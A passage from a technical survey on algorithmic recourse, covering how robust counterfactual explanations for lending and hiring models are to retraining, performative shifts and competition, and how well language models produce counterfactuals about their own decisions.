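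Leaving failed searches out of the average cost can't explain the best results. On California Housing, every search succeeded for both networks. On Give Me Some Credit, 3% of searches failed after the new training, and the average cost fell from 3.04 to 1.03. The failed searches would need an average cost of about 68 to cancel that reduction.

Finally, Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a valid counterfactual is of little use if the changes it requires are too hard to make. This is right, but it doesn't help people for whom the search found no counterfactual.

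### Does adversarial training make recourse harder?

Counterfactual training borrows part of its objective from adversarial training, which seems to be bad for applicants when used alone. In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They varied the size of the input change that the models were trained to withstand from 0 (ordinary training) to 0.3. They then looked for counterfactuals with four recourse methods, including Wachter and colleagues' search, C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres.

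Recourse cost more on the adversarially trained models, and the gap widened as the training became stronger. Krishna and colleagues plot the increases without stating their size. Success rates also fell, averaging zero at training strengths above 0.2. On the Adult dataset, making the networks deeper or wider changed neither result.

The loan example shows how this can happen. Suppose a past borrower with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 defaulted, and the bank wants its model to withstand changes of 0.4 in each feature, in the units used for cost. The model should then refuse someone with an income of 48 and a debt of 8, whom the original model approves with a score of 0.12. Training pushes the boundary away from the defaulter, so the applicant, whose file is identical to the defaulter's, needs a larger change to be approved. A borrower who repaid has the opposite effect, because the model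 should then approve everyone close to that borrower. Krishna and colleagues' theorems limit the gap in cost in both directions, so they don't settle which effect is larger, and the evidence that costs rise comes from the experiments.

Approval may still have been possible where the success rate was zero. A logistic regression has a straight boundary, so a large enough change will cross it, provided the weights aren't all zero and the features can move that far. The searches had limited resources and probably stopped before finding such a change, which fits Altmeyer and colleagues' explanation of their own failures. Extra search doesn't seem to remove the higher cost, however, because Krishna and colleagues saw a similar trend in cost after increasing the number of iterations.

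Most of this is compatible with the 2026 results. Success rates fell in both studies, and with all features free, counterfactual training raised the cost on five of nine datasets. The studies differ on protected features, which plain adversarial training doesn't account for. When some features were protected, counterfactual training usually lowered the cost. Krishna and colleagues also didn't measure plausibility. Some of the low-cost counterfactuals that disappeared may have been adversarial examples, which an applicant is better off without. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute the higher costs on handwritten digits to the loss of such examples.

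### Accuracy, gaming and what a lender owes applicants

A lender might object that a model that makes approval easier to get will approve people who can't repay, or people who have only learned what to write on the form. Ross and colleagues' COMPAS result supports the worry about accuracy. In a side experiment relevant to gaming, they trained a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and counted swapping one noun or adjective for its antonym as a permitted change. The share of negative verdicts that a single swap could reverse rose from 24% to 95%, while accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 86.2%. In their example, "no emotional pulse" becomes "no unexcited pulse", which doesn't make the review positive. The models were more robust on the tabular data, where three kinds of deliberate perturbation to the changeable features made less than 3 points of difference between their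 models and ordinary ones.

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) examines what happens to accuracy across a whole population once people act on the advice. In lending, the effect depends largely on whether applicants' chance of repaying changes along with their data. If it does, a lender that chooses its model with recourse in mind can make fewer errors. If it doesn't, the lender can tighten its model until the same people get loans as before. Its error rate is then no better than without recourse, and applicants have to make changes to get loans they would have had anyway.

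The reply to the objection is that a lender owes the people it judges more than accuracy. Ross and colleagues argue that recourse may be necessary in some settings because it gives people agency over decisions that affect their lives. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) go further in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, saying that emerging legislation requires actionable steps after a negative decision. The EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet does not require such steps.

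This reply is convincing where two models predict about equally well, as Kanamori and colleagues' forests mostly did, because the lender loses little accuracy by choosing the one that leaves people a way to qualify. It is weaker where a model makes approval reachable by approving nearly everyone, since a borrower who defaults is also worse off. It also depends on the kind of change, because repaying a debt probably makes the next loan safer, while restating one's working hours on a form does not.

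Fairness also depends on who can make the permitted changes. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a lender could misuse their method by steering its model towards features such as education, which disadvantaged groups may find harder to change. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that the usual standard, giving groups recourse at equal cost, has limits. On the Adult dataset, Ross and colleagues found that the ordinary model offered approval or recourse to white people more often than to others, and that their training narrowed the gap or, at some settings, reversed it.

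## Does the advice still work after the model is retrained?

Even a lender that trains its model with recourse in mind will eventually retrain it, and by then some applicants will have spent months following the old advice. In the loan example, if retraining lowers the constant in the bank's formula from −1.0 to −1.1, the applicant scores −0.1 after repaying 6 and is refused. Repaying 7, which costs 17% more, would still get her the loan.

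The protection from such a margin depends on how far refits move the boundary. Suppose each refit shifts the constant by a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A repayment of 6 then fails after half of all refits, a repayment of 7 after 16%, and a repayment of 8 after 2%. The first extra unit of repayment therefore lowers the failure rate by 34 percentage points, and the second lowers it by only 14.

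### Failure rates after retraining

Retraining a model can move its decision boundary even if the data stay the same. Neural networks start training from random weights, and two runs can produce equally accurate models that disagree about particular applicants. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies by Pawelczyk and others (2020) and Black and others (2021), which found that this variation alone can invalidate recourse. An applicant can therefore follow the advice and still be rejected.

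Banks more often retrain because they have new data. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made the first attempt to measure how this affects recourse. They trained a model on one dataset and computed counterfactuals for the people it rejected. Then they trained the same type of model on a second dataset and counted how many of those counterfactuals the new model rejected. They used bail records from 1978 and 1980 to test a change over time; school records from Jordan and Kuwait, a change of place; and the original and corrected versions of German Credit, the correction of faulty data. The table shows how many counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed on the second model.

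| Model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Schools, Jordan to Kuwait | German Credit, original to corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Linear support vector classifier | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

No type of model gave reliable counterfactuals on all three pairs, and high accuracy did not prevent failures. The logistic regression on the bail data was 94% accurate before the refit and 95% after it, yet almost all of its counterfactuals failed. The choice of explainer also mattered. With the support vector classifier on the bail data, only 3% of the counterfactuals from an integer-programming method failed, compared with all of those from Wachter and colleagues' method. On German Credit, all of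 the integer-programming method's counterfactuals failed and none of Wachter and colleagues' did. A third method, which accounts for causal links between features, had no failures on one German Credit model and a 96% failure rate on another.

These early results show that retraining can invalidate recourse, but they range from 0% to 100%, so a particular lender can't tell much from them about what to expect. The two school datasets had only about 125 pupils each, and a school in Jordan would be unlikely to switch to a model trained only on pupils in Kuwait. A bank that adds one year of records to ten years of old ones would probably see a smaller shift than any of those tested. The real-data tests also had no control, such as a refit on a fresh sample from 1978, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

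Rawal and colleagues also prove that lower-cost counterfactuals are more likely to fail after a refit. Their proof assumes that the boundary's movement averages zero and that the options being compared start, on average, equally far from the old boundary. Under the second assumption, any extra cost takes the applicant farther beyond the boundary, which protects her. In the loan example, extra cost doesn't add distance. The raise of 15 costs more than the repayment of 6, but both end at a score of exactly 0, so the new constant invalidates both.

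For a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ away from the applicants, Rawal and colleagues calculate the share of counterfactuals that fail as

1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the search overshot the old boundary. If the boundary moves by exactly that average, 63% of the counterfactuals fail. If the search had overshot twice as far, 39% would. The formula assumes that a search is equally likely to stop at each step, which is convenient for the mathematics but doesn't describe a well-designed search.

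In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues used the two versions of German Credit to test seven methods designed to withstand model changes. They generated advice with a neural network trained on the original data and checked it on a network trained on the corrected data. Their measure, future validity, is the share of all cases in which the advice works on both networks. That total includes cases in which the method failed on the first network; the last column below excludes them.

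| Method | Valid on the first network | Valid on both (future validity) | Share of valid advice that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 46% |

Six of the seven methods lost about a quarter or more of their valid advice after the kind of change they were designed to withstand. LARR's perfect result calls for some caution, because it failed for everyone on the COMPAS network. Ahmed and colleagues did not include a non-robust method in this test, so it doesn't show how much the robust designs helped. All the advice for Rawal and colleagues' larger network stayed valid on the same pair of datasets without a robust method, which suggests that the details of the network and its training matter a great deal.

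### Planning for the worst refit

ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), a method from 2021, treats retraining as a contest. The explainer proposes a counterfactual, an imaginary opponent picks the retrained model that treats it worst, and the explainer looks for the counterfactual that does best against that opponent. Write x for the person's data, x′ for the counterfactual, θ for the model's weights and θ₀ for their present values. ROAR solves

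minimise over x′ the maximum over θ of: loss(f_θ(x′), 1) + λ × c(x, x′)

where θ may be any set of weights within a distance α of θ₀. The loss is small when the model f_θ gives the counterfactual the desired decision, c is the cost of the change, and λ sets the balance between them, as in the search for an ordinary counterfactual. Only the maximum is new.

The answer depends on how the lender measures the distance between two models. To put the loan model's weights on one scale, count income in units of 20 and debt in units of 10. The score becomes 0.8 × income − 1.0 × debt − 1.0, and the applicant has an income of 2.0 and a debt of 1.2. Suppose α is 0.1, and replace the loss with a simple requirement that the worst model approve her:

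| What a refit may change | Worst case for the applicant | Repayment needed | Cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The present model | 6 | 0.60 | – |
| The constant, by up to 0.1 | Constant falls to −1.1 | 7 | 0.70 | 17% |
| All three numbers, by up to 0.1 in total | Income weight falls to 0.7 | 8 | 0.80 | 33% |
| All three numbers, by up to 0.1 each | All three move against her | 9.3 | 0.93 | 55% |

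In the third row, the opponent puts all of the permitted change into the income weight because her income of 2.0 multiplies any change there. This row limits the total change, or L¹ norm. The last row limits the change to each number separately, which is a limit on the L^∞ norm. The separate limits permit far more damage, especially in a model with many features.

Finding the best counterfactual is hard because the worst refit depends on which counterfactual is chosen. One that relies on a high income, for example, is most vulnerable to a change in the income weight. ROAR uses gradient methods, which can settle on a poor answer. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) avoids this problem for linear models and for models such as logistic regression that convert a linear score into a probability. Under the L¹ limit, the worst refit always changes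 a single weight by the full α, up or down, so a model with d features has only 2d candidates for the worst refit. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the best counterfactual among those for which that candidate is the worst refit, which is an easy problem. It then returns the best of the 2d answers.

The paper states this result for every L^p norm with 1 ≤ p < ∞, but the argument about a single weight works only for p = 1. With p = 2, for example, an opponent does more damage by spreading the change over several weights. This doesn't affect the experiments, which used the L¹ limit.

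Kyaw and colleagues scored the methods by worst-case loss plus λ times the distance, where lower is better. On logistic regressions for German Credit and for small-business loans in California, ROAR's score under the L¹ limit was 21% to 2,500% above the optimum. The 2,500% figure exaggerates the gap, since it compares ROAR's average of 1.04, with a spread of 1.75, to an optimal average of 0.04. For neural networks, the optimal algorithm uses a linear approximation of the model near each person, so it is no longer guaranteed to find the optimum. ROAR's score was only 1% to 9% higher than that algorithm's on German Credit, but 70% to 490% higher on the business loans.

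Advice that holds up against the worst refit an algorithm allows for can still fail after a real one. On the business loans, the optimal algorithm could protect every counterfactual from a logistic regression's worst permitted refit, and no version of ROAR could. But when Kyaw and colleagues fitted a model to later data, a version of ROAR offered the better balance of distance and success at the lower success rates. They suspect that the later model lay well outside the range of changes their algorithm allowed for. A lender has to choose α, the limit on those changes, before it knows how much the next refit will change the model. A larger α makes the advice less likely to fail but can make applicants do more than they need to.

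That extra effort can be considerable. On Ahmed and colleagues' linear models for COMPAS and Credit, both ROAR and the search method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded every time, but ROAR's counterfactuals were about four times as far from the original data as those from the search method. ROAR also changed all 20 features on Credit, including the fixed ones. Part of the extra effort comes from ROAR itself, since Kyaw and colleagues' optimal counterfactuals changed far fewer features than ROAR's.

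### Simulated shifts during training

For a neural network it is difficult to say which changes in the weights are realistic, because the same numerical change can matter greatly in one connection and hardly at all in another. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *RoCourseNet*, simulate changes in the data instead and let those change the model. RoCourseNet extends CounterNet, the design that trains a predictor and a counterfactual generator together. For each batch of training records, the program takes these steps:

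1. It updates the predictor to make its predictions more accurate.
2. It shifts the records slightly, by at most ε in each feature, and gives a copy of the predictor a few rounds of training on the shifted records. It then adjusts the shifts so that the copy rejects more of the generator's counterfactuals, and repeats the process.
3. It updates the generator so that its counterfactuals succeed on the hostile copy and stay close to the original records.

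The limit ε starts small and grows, so the generator faces mild shifts before severe ones.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 449,152 business loans from 16 different years, on the two versions of German Credit, and on pupils from two schools. They trained on one part of each dataset, such as a single year, and checked the advice on models trained on the other parts. Each cell in the table gives the share of counterfactuals that worked on those other models, followed by their distance from the original data.

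| Method | Loans | German Credit | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 89% / 7.4 | 77% / 4.6 | 67% / 15.2 |
| ROAR | 92% / 7.6 | 79% / 4.9 | 82% / 11.9 |
| CounterNet | 64% / 6.7 | 71% / 5.7 | 86% / 18.6 |
| RoCourseNet | 97% / 6.6 | 96% / 6.9 | 100% / 16.5 |

RoCourseNet had the highest success rate on every dataset. On the loans, it achieved this with slightly smaller changes than the other methods. On German Credit, its changes were 49% larger than those of the ordinary search, but its failure rate was 4% instead of 23%. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger changes on the two small datasets to a lack of training data, and found that RoCourseNet's trade-off between size of change and success rate on the loans improved as they gave it more records. The models for "other years" in the loan test include those for earlier years, so the test only partly measures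 how well the advice holds up under future models.

CounterNet's results suggest that joint training alone does not make advice reliable. On the loan data and German Credit, its counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining less often than those from the ordinary post-hoc search. They stayed valid more often only on the pupil data. A generator that closely fits one model's decision boundary will not necessarily fit the retrained model's boundary.

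Generators that explain a finished model can also gain this protection, without joint training. When Guo and colleagues trained such generators on the same simulated shifts, one simple generator's success rate on other models rose from 61% to 91%, and the rate for VAE-CF, an older design, rose from 69% to 81%. (The paper attributes these results to the Adult dataset, but the RoCourseNet figures beside them are the ones for the loan data, so the test probably used that instead.) The improved simple generator came within about 6 points of RoCourseNet, a gap smaller than the variation in either method's results. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on shifted models.

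### Agreement among equally good models

Another approach is to look for counterfactuals that many different models would accept. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* that models trained on the same data disagree most where records are sparse. Their method, DensityFlow, trains a classifier to distinguish real records from random noise, uses the classifier's scores to estimate where real records are dense, and steers each counterfactual towards those areas.

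Tan and colleagues checked the results on seven types of classifier, including a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model. On Adult, DensityFlow's counterfactuals got the desired decision from the seven classifiers 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the best of four rival methods, and required the smallest changes. On HELOC, a rival method did about equally well with smaller changes. On COMPAS, where the classifiers themselves were right about 68% of the time, even DensityFlow succeeded only 73% of the time. Removing the density estimate lowered success on all four real datasets, including from 90% to 82% on Adult. These results give applicants a practical reason to accept a more plausible counterfactual even if it requires larger changes, since it is more likely to still work after the model changes. This approach may serve people with unusual records less well because,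 as Tan and colleagues point out, some groups are sparsely represented in historical data.

### When the advice causes the shift

The remedies so far treat changes in the model as independent of the advice. But if many people follow the same advice, they change the data used to train the next model. König and colleagues give the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. Its model has learned that qualified people often have a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The company could advise a rejected applicant to earn the degree or to post code more often. The degree course teaches software engineering, so future models will probably keep rewarding it. GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and applicants can generate it with tools that post automatically every day.

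Suppose 100 applicants have busy profiles and 80 of them are qualified. The model accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts everyone with a busy profile. Then 150 rejected applicants, 30 of them qualified, follow the advice and inflate their activity. Now 110 of the 250 people with busy profiles are qualified, or 44%, so the retrained model rejects them all. The advice has failed for the people who followed it and harmed the skilled programmers who were already active.

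König and colleagues call a recourse method performatively valid if following its advice does not undo its own approvals in this way. Write D(x) for the original model's decision on a file x, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Write D′(x) for the decision of the best possible model fitted to a mixture of the old records and the records of people who acted on the advice. The method is performatively valid for a group of people if

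D′(x) ≥ D(x)

for every file x in the group, whatever the proportions of the mixture.

They prove that this holds if, among people with identical files, those who acted on the advice are as likely to be qualified as those who already had such a file. The example doesn't meet this condition, since 80% of the people who were already active are qualified but only 20% of those who inflated their profiles are.

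Their main theorem shows that if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, the condition can fail in only two ways. Both involve effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, not causes, such as the degree. Either the advice tells people to change an effect, or an effect influences who gets advice and what it tells them to do.

Because of the second source, even advice to earn a degree can fail. In König and colleagues' example, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and all of them are active on GitHub. Among people without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only those 45% are active. The model rejects people who have neither a degree nor any activity, and they have the least "autonomy", a hidden trait that also affects qualification. If they all earn the degree, only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the share of qualified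 people among active degree-holders falls to 43%, and the next model rejects everyone with that profile. The degree did help some of them, but the first model had used GitHub activity to select a group that benefits less than average from a degree.

König and colleagues describe two situations in which advice to change only causes is safe. In one, the hidden influences have changed by the second decision, as a person's mood might. In the other, they stay the same, but the relationships between the variables are simple enough that the old and new files contain the same information about the hidden influences. This is true when each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.

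Simulations also tested three methods in five artificial settings and one based on data about college grades, each with one cause and one effect. Ordinary counterfactual explanations look for the nearest file that the model accepts. Causal recourse looks for the easiest action that will probably get the person accepted, taking its knock-on effects into account. Improvement-focused causal recourse looks for the easiest action that will probably make the person qualified. On the college data, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed either of the first two methods by nearly 80%. For improvement-focused recourse, the acceptance rate did not change in any setting, including some that the theorems don't cover.

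The contrast is this large partly because König and colleagues made the effect easier to change than the cause. The first two methods therefore always recommended changing the effect, and the third never did. The simulations show what happens when many people follow such advice, but not how often lenders give it. Improvement-focused recourse also requires knowledge of causes and effects that few lenders have. Debt, for instance, may be both a cause and an effect. An applicant who repays 6 out of her income has lower monthly payments and can more easily afford a new loan. One who borrows 6 from a relative to clear the recorded debt improves only her file, because she still owes the money.

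A safety margin doesn't help against this kind of failure. If the next model ignores GitHub activity, posting twice as much code won't get anyone an interview. It also doesn't matter whether the explainer was trained before, during or after the model, because the problem is the recommended action itself. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing the model and the advice together. Its procedure predicts how people will respond to a linear model's advice, retrains the model on the predicted responses, and repeats this until the model stops changing. The paper proves that the procedure converges if people's responses are weak enough, and that the advice then no longer makes the model obsolete.

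Competition can make the advice fail even if nobody retrains the model. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers lenders and universities that can accept only a fixed number of people, so the score needed for acceptance rises as rejected applicants improve their applications. In his experiments, people who aimed for the old threshold had to make demanding changes but were accepted hardly more often than if they had done nothing.

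### Should lenders honour the advice they have given?

Robust methods put the burden on applicants, who have to make a larger change in case the model is retrained. A lender could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice within, say, two years, whatever the current model predicts. Rawal and colleagues write that a decision-maker must be able to honour the recourse it has issued, because a broken promise harms the applicant and damages the institution's credibility. Guo and colleagues say the same of a bank that updates its model after giving advice. Both groups use this point to argue for studying or building more robust advice, but a promise to approve would address the problem directly.

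The case for a promise is that the lender controls the retraining and can estimate how far the boundary tends to move, while the applicant can do neither. If the bank instead adds a safety margin and tells all its applicants to repay 7 rather than 6, those whom the next model would have approved anyway make the extra repayment unnecessarily. With a promise, the bank bears a cost only when the retrained model rejects someone who followed the advice, and that cost may be small. The applicant's new score of −0.1 corresponds to a 47.5% chance of the good outcome under the standard logistic formula, compared with 50% at the threshold, so the bank would be accepting slightly more risk than its current policy allows.

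The case against honouring the advice is strongest if the old model was wrong. If the bank discovers an error in its data and finds that people with the recommended profile usually default, honouring the advice would mean making loans it expects to fail, which would also hurt the borrowers. The software company would have to interview everyone who had inflated a GitHub profile. If the number of places is fixed, each promise the institution keeps also takes a place from another applicant who may be better qualified.

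These objections are better reasons to limit the promise than to reject it. A lender could set an expiry date, exclude applicants whose other circumstances have worsened, and recommend only changes that make repayment more likely. It would also need to keep a record of what it told each person. The EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet doesn't oblige lenders to do any of this. A lender unwilling to make the promise could still tell applicants when it expects to retrain the model, so they know how long they can rely on its advice.

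## Do language models give reliable counterfactuals about their own decisions?

A large language model can both decide a case and explain its decision. When asked how the case would have to differ for it to decide the other way, the model writes an altered version, which researchers call a self-generated counterfactual. If counterfactuals fail because the explainer is too far removed from the model, self-generated ones should be among the best available, since the same network with the same weights produces both the decision and the explanation.

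A researcher can check a model's counterfactual by submitting the altered case in a new conversation, so that the earlier decision can't influence the new one, and reading the result. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found that their self-generated counterfactuals do not always change their predictions.

### Mapping every decision

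Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured how much unnecessary change the counterfactuals contained. That requires knowing the smallest change that would have worked, which is very hard to find in ordinary text because there are endless ways to reword it. They therefore built three small tasks with every possible case included:

| Task | Features | Possible cases |
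|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Is this house worth over $1.5 million? | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

The model decided each case from a short text describing it. The full set of answers shows exactly where the model's decision boundary lies, so the nearest case with the other decision can be looked up. The counterfactual only has to match the model's own decisions, so the model doesn't have to be right about house prices.

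Distance is the size of the change in each feature divided by that feature's full range, averaged across all features. A distance of 0 means no change, and 1 means every feature moves from one extreme to the other. Excess distance uses the same units and is averaged over valid counterfactuals only.

The tests covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. One prompt asked for a revised case that would get the other answer. Another asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate its distance from the original case. The table averages the published results over the seven models.

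| Task | Simple request: valid | Simple request: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the prompt didn't ask for a small change, the language models' counterfactuals nearly always crossed the decision boundary but changed the input much more than necessary. When the prompt did ask for one, the changes were usually too small to cross the boundary. The strongest model, o3, gave valid counterfactuals every time on the simple request, but only 32% to 50% of the time when asked for the smallest change. A competent search on a trained model handles this trade-off between validity and the size of the change far better.

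The small excess distances in the last column make the models look better than they are because they exclude the failures. Mayne and colleagues explain that a tiny edit works when the original case happens to be close to the boundary, so the edit is also close to the minimum. On house prices, the models found an exact minimum in about 12% of cases, more than half of their valid answers.

### A house that shrank by three quarters

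In one example, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, valued a house at over $1.5 million. The house had an area of 8,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors. When asked to revise the house so that its answer would be "below", the model considered an area of 500 square feet, wrote that this "might be too extreme", and chose 2,000. It also cut the bathrooms to 2 and the floors to 2.

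| Feature | Change | Full range | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 6,000 | 9,500 | 0.63 |
| Bedrooms | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bathrooms | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Floors | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The average distance is 0.41. Mayne and colleagues don't report the nearest house that the model would have valued lower. If reducing the area to 6,000 had been enough, for example, that change would have a distance of only 0.05, and the excess would be 0.36. The owner would learn only that a much smaller house is worth less, which is already obvious.

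The model's written reasoning covers what makes houses expensive in general and includes no prediction of the model's own answer about the smaller house. Mayne and colleagues read 30 such traces from the same model and found no explicit attempt at self-prediction. Other models followed the same approach and proposed extreme changes. When o3 had to raise a valuation above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases.

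### Why sharing the weights is not enough

Poor arithmetic can't explain the failures of the stronger models. In a separate test, Mayne and colleagues asked each model to pick the closest of four houses by the same distance measure. The models that reason in writing were right at least 98% of the time, and the others 58% to 72%. Twenty rewordings of the request also made little difference to the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Three other distance measures showed the same pattern for that model. (The paper attributes this last check to the house-price task, but its figures match those for income.)

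Mayne and colleagues then told DeepSeek-R1 70B to propose at least five candidates, predict its own answer to each, and move closer or further away accordingly. Validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, while excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the model reduces a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet and predicts that this will bring its valuation below the threshold. The model's predictions of its own answers were often wrong, though the researchers did not measure how often.

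They suggest this happens because training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. By contrast, CounterNet's generator learned from its failed counterfactuals, and a gradient search uses the model's score for each candidate. A language model that writes a counterfactual in one reply has neither kind of feedback. Although it has the same weights as the model it is explaining, it can't run them on the altered case, so it has to guess the response much as an outsider would.

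### Newer tests

Larger models are better at writing counterfactuals that change their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another. With the basic prompt, validity on the reviews rose from 3% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 82% for one with 70 billion, and from 17% to 94% across the Qwen family. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points on average. The gains nearly stopped among the largest models, with Qwen's 32-billion and 72-billion versions within 2 points of each other on both tasks.

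These results are compatible with the 2025 ones. The prompt asked for minimal changes, but replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an easy way to reverse a review, whereas nothing in a description of a house shows where the model's threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how much of the original text survived and did not search for the smallest edit that would have worked, so the edits could still be larger than necessary.

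Asking a model to list the words behind its decision before editing them had mixed effects. The edits usually became smaller and closer to the words human annotators had marked as important. But validity fell for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks; for the largest, it fell from 94% to 83% on reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such prompts can make explanations look better without making them truer to the model. Their figures are more mixed, since validity was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons.

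Models did worse on medical questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked for the smallest realistic change that would make a particular wrong option correct. Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded. One question asked for a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, and a model succeeded by raising the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, a model changed a man with bowel disease to a woman, and its answer stayed the same. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for only 63.3%.

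This test was stricter than the others because the answer had to change to one chosen option and another model had to judge the edit to the question plausible. No clinician checked those judgements. The program picked the target option mechanically, so some questions may have had no small, realistic edit that led to it.

### Letting the model query itself

A model doesn't have to predict its own decision on a changed input if it can query itself with that input. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested such predictions on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model were asked what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, and their answers were compared with their decisions on files that omitted both. Asking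 GPT-4.1 to imagine not knowing these details moved its answers further from the decisions it made without them. The average gap was 9.24 on a log-odds scale, compared with 3.85 when it decided on the full file with no instruction to ignore anything.

The models then received a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. A correctly edited prompt returns the true counterfactual decision, but the models often didn't use the tool. GPT-4.1 called it in 35% of cases when asked what it would have decided without the information, and the Qwen model in 8%. Some calls were also flawed because the edited file still revealed the person's gender through words such as "he" or "she".

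A similar tool could help with recourse. DeepSeek-R1 70B could have tested smaller areas for the 8,000-square-foot house, halving the range each time. If reducing the area never raises the model's valuation, four queries would find the largest area that gives the desired prediction with the other features unchanged. Finding the smallest overall change across several features would take more queries, and the model would then be running the same kind of post-hoc search as any other explainer.

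### Training for better counterfactuals

Training can also supply the missing feedback. In *Macro*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had each model write several counterfactuals for a text, scored them by whether they changed the model's prediction and how little of the text they altered, and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. Across four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven languages, validity rose by an average of 12.55% relative to step-by-step prompting, and the edits were no larger. The absolute gains were modest. For the smallest Gemma model, average validity rose from 62% to 68% on one topic-sorting task and from 53% to 60% on the other, so 32% and 40% of its counterfactuals still failed.

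Such training may also change the decisions that the model is supposed to explain. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models can learn to predict their own behaviour from records of it, but that the training shifts the behaviour, so the predictions may describe how the model behaved before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), however, presents evidence that a trained model can describe its changed behaviour more accurately than the fixed examples it learned from do.

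Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on the easier task of predicting whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. After training on many such experiments, models made better predictions about new cases, including kinds they had not trained on. But the test included only edits that shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, which counted as effective, or by at most 15, which counted as ineffective. It excluded edits with effects in between, where a decision boundary is hardest to place.

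### Predicting decisions without locating the boundary

An explanation can tell people something about a model even if it can't tell them exactly what to change. In a 2026 study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model decided a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. An observer, which was another language model, then predicted the first model's decision on a similar real case, once without the explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them differing in one or two features. The score is

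gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%.

The loan example shows how this is consistent with the poor counterfactuals. Suppose a language model makes the bank's decisions, happens to follow the bank's formula, and explains that it refused the applicant because her debt of 12 is too high for an income of 40. An observer can correctly predict that it would approve someone with the same income and a debt of 3, and refuse someone with an income of 44 and a debt of 12. But the observer can't tell from the explanation whether the applicant has to repay 5 or 6 to get the loan.

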